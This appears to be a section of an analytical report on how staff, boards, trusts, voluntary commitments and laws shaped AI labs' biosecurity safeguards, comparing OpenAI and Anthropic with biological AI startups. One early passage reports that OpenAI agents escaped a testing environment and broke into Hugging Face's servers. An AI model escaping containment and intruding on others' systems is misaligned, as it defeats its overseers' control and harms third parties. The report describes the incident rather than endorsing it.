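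OpenAI employees signed another public letter in 2026, this time supporting a competitor, Anthropic, in its dispute with the US military over how the military could use its models. Like the earlier letter, it was not about biology. Companies usually object that a limit will send customers to their rivals, but that objection is weaker if the rivals' staff want the same limit. The military still ended Anthropic's contract.

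In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. The dispute followed an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

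OpenAI said its own investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe what the researchers had done. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

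Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the three shared and with whom. Both accounts may be partly right, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, limits on misuse could weaken too, because outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them which tests went badly. OpenAI fired the researchers despite their expertise, their specific complaint and worldwide press coverage.

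### How OpenAI's staff restored its chief executive

OpenAI's employees used their power most effectively in November 2023, when they helped bring back Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the board answered to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors.

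Senior staff had helped to start the crisis. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told directors she had doubts about Altman. She, Sutskever and the director Helen Toner then began to document his conduct. When the directors were reluctant to explain the dismissal, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain it or resign, or the executive team would quit.

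By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories, who included Sutskever and Murati, demanded that the three directors who still supported Altman's removal reverse it and resign. Altman returned on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

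Investors wanted the same result. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital had put hundreds of millions of dollars into OpenAI, and their stakes could have become worthless, according to Fortune (2023). Its reporter also understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the staff letter. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return (South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The letter doesn't show how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, for the money, or because everyone around them was signing.

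The revolt at OpenAI met three of the four conditions for stakeholder pressure. The employees controlled something the company could not do without, made it conditional on a specific act, and would know at once whether the board had complied. Microsoft's willingness to hire them made their threat credible. The revolt did not meet the fourth condition because the employees wanted their chief executive, Sam Altman, back rather than a misuse limit. It would be hard to build the same coalition around a misuse limit, because Altman's return protected the value of everyone's shares and a limit might reduce it.

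An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, prompted Altman's dismissal, though Stokel-Walker notes that the precise dynamics remain contested. It is probably too simple to describe the crisis as a contest between a cautious board and a commercially minded workforce, as many people remember it. Whatever their reasons, the directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last against almost the entire staff.

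### What the labs' boards can stop now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, the legal form that EvolutionaryScale also used. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a minority of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

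Normally, however, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee has to choose to intervene. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which should help. Halting one release is also a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, so the committee might succeed where the directors failed in 2023.

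Anthropic has a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent group of five people with no financial interest in the company. The original design, set out in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), let the trustees choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions.

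Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, the trust keeps its main power, to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and several classes of shares divide the other votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how these classes work in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

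| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters and the remaining directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | The same matters as Class F, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
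| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Public investors therefore can't impose a misuse limit on Anthropic or remove one. Even if every other shareholder supported a proposal like the one Azzad filed at Thermo Fisher, the founders could defeat it. Amazon and Google, which supply computing power as well as money, could apply pressure through their contracts but not through their shares.

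The trust has a board majority only when all four of its seats are filled. Shortly before the listing, one was empty, which left the trust with three directors and shareholders with three. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer. The trustees could change that only by filling the seat. Under the S-1, they also have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen any explicit rule that managers must let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

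Other people may also be able to overrule the trust. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it was in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier reported that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

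If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees have a formal vote in a dispute between management and the body that guards the mission. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023. Anthropic's employees could use theirs to stop the founders from weakening the trust, or to side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Serving on the committee gives Narasimhan a clear reason to ask how someone might misuse Anthropic's models. The readable parts of Novartis's contract with Generate:Biomedicines do not give Novartis a similar role at that startup.

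### How biological startups compare

Public records on startups are much thinner, but Generate, EvolutionaryScale and Lila Sciences have each disclosed enough for a partial comparison.

| Factor | OpenAI and Anthropic | Biological startups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff numbers | OpenAI had 770 employees during the 2023 revolt and about 4,500 in 2026 | 25 people co-wrote the ESM3 paper |
| Safety teams | Established teams test models before release | Lila is building a team, and EvolutionaryScale asked outside scientists to review ESM3-open |
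| Board composition | A nonprofit or trust chooses most or all of the directors | Investors usually hold seats, and the venture firm Flagship Pioneering founded both Generate and Lila |
| Mission clauses | Both are public benefit corporations | EvolutionaryScale was one too |
| Press attention | The dismissal of three researchers made international news | Reporters mostly cover funding rounds, drug deals and new models |
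| Customers | Very large numbers of people and businesses | Two drug companies supplied Generate's programme revenue in early 2026 |
| Rivals | A few labs that compete for the same staff and users | Other startups, drug companies' own teams and free academic models |

The mission clause matters less than it might seem. EvolutionaryScale had the same legal form as the two labs and offered its commercial models without the viral filter. The directors of such a company decide how to balance purpose against profit, and outsiders can rarely sue over that decision. The labs are more distinctive in having a nonprofit or trust, rather than the shareholders, choose most of their directors.

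Investors are much more likely to hold the deciding board seats at a biological startup than at a language-model lab. This could help a scientist who wants a biosecurity limit if the investors agree, but if they want a quick release, the scientist has no trustee or safety committee to turn to. Lila's team may eventually fill part of this gap, though it reports to the company's managers.

Customers may be the most important difference. OpenAI can refuse to answer questions about enhancing viruses without upsetting most of its users, because they have never asked one. If Generate's employees demanded similar limits and these upset Novartis or Amgen, the company could lose a far larger share of its revenue.

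Now that Generate is publicly listed, small shareholders can try to raise questions at its annual meeting. A scientist at the company who wants a biosecurity limit could gain allies this way, but someone would first have to interest the shareholders in the risk of misuse.

### The safeguards of 2025

Early in 2025, the leading labs still said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Between May and August, four labs each announced that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. The labs' case for releasing these models now depended on safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous capabilities.

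The main safeguard was a classifier, a separate program that checks for and blocks dangerous content. The labs also promised to protect their weights from theft.

| Lab | First model concerned | When | What the lab disclosed about its safeguards against misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | A reasonable outline of its classifiers and decent evidence that they were robust |
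| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | A similar outline, with somewhat less detail |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Almost nothing beyond its use of classifiers |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August 2025, a month after release | That it used filters, without saying what they were |

(The last column follows AI Lab Watch's judgements.)

No public evidence connects any of these decisions to a staff protest or a demand from directors. The resignations and letters of 2024 were mostly about other matters. Boards had taken some more routine steps earlier: Anthropic's board approved the company's safety policy in September 2023, and a year later OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay releases. Approving a policy that managers wrote does not put pressure on them, although it may make the policy harder to drop quietly.

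The four labs also had different boards. Anthropic had its trust and OpenAI its nonprofit, whereas Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, and xAI had no comparable independent body. All four announced safeguards within about three months, so a special board structure can't have been necessary for doing so. It may have affected the quality of their work, since Anthropic and OpenAI published the best evidence. But four companies are too few to separate the effect of a board from that of having more safety staff or founders who cared more about the subject.

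### Do the labs' published frameworks explain the gap?

The labs' earlier commitments better explain the timing. Each lab had published a framework, at least in draft, that covered biological weapons and linked certain test results to safeguards. When the models improved, the labs had to either act or explain publicly why they had not. A startup without a framework doesn't face that choice, and if it never tests its model for dangerous capabilities, it may not know that the model has them.

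Employees deserve some of the credit for the frameworks. Anthropic was founded largely by people who left OpenAI in part because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The OpenAI resignations of 2020 and 2021 may therefore have done more to spread biological safeguards than any later protest, because the people who left built a competitor that other labs felt they had to match. In October 2023, before the board acted against Altman, OpenAI had already announced the team that would write its framework, so the framework was not simply a response to that crisis.

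The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing models for biological risks and protecting weights, also pushed them toward biosecurity limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum.

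No biological AI startup was among the 16 companies that made the commitments. The commitments covered only generative models more powerful than the existing frontier, so a typical protein model would have fallen outside them in any case. The government asked for commitments from the labs but not from the startups, which could explain part of the gap between them without any pressure from staff or boards.

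These promises are weak, however. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, because Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that they had kept their promises. Some may have good security that they keep secret, but outsiders can't tell. Companies can also change the frameworks they wrote. AI Lab Watch points out that Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it, by excluding many insiders from the people it had to guard against. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they might relax their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones.

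### Did new laws make the difference?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that excludes most biological AI startups.

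SB 53 would not cover these startups even if they were richer. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the largest version of ESM3 used about a hundredth of that. A protein model may also be too specialised to count as general-purpose under the law.

These laws will make it harder for the labs to abandon their frameworks, but they don't explain why the labs adopted biological safeguards. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after all four labs had acted. The labs may have been preparing for rules they expected. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers had known about them for more than a year. Those duties plausibly influenced all four labs, although they left the choice of safeguards largely to the companies.

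The California law could widen the gap in power between employees at language-model labs and those at biological startups. It protects some staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, particularly those who assess or manage serious safety incidents. A scientist who does similar work at a small protein-design company must rely on more general whistleblower laws, which may not help if the company has done nothing illegal.

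### Large audiences and easy filters

Labs with hundreds of millions of users have more potential attackers among those users and more reporters testing their products, and they can expect more of the blame after an attack. Mass use probably makes managers more willing to pay for safeguards, but what the models could do seems to have mattered more, judging by when the labs introduced them. ChatGPT already had an enormous audience in 2023, two years before OpenAI said that one of its models needed these protections. Google DeepMind announced its safeguards with Deep Think, which at first was available only to subscribers paying about $250 a month.

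The remaining explanation is that language is easier to filter than protein sequences, because a user who wants help making a virus more transmissible has to say so in words. The labs also run most of their best models on their own servers, where a filter works. Almost all the protected frontier language models in Epoch AI's census have a filter.

One case suggests that ease of filtering doesn't fully explain why language-model labs adopt safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of the language model gpt-oss, so it could not rely on a classifier to monitor users. Instead, it filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and tried fine-tuning the model on biology to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI, which already had specialists, a framework and a reputation to protect, did this expensive work on a model it gave away.

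Google DeepMind did more to protect its language model than its protein model, with much the same board and safety staff. It blocked only a few viral proteins on AlphaFold 3's server in 2024, but the following year it put classifiers on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The difference may be reasonable, because the company had judged that AlphaFold 3 added little risk. But it means that a biological startup could hire the labs' safety staff and copy their boards, and still end up with fewer limits than the labs have.
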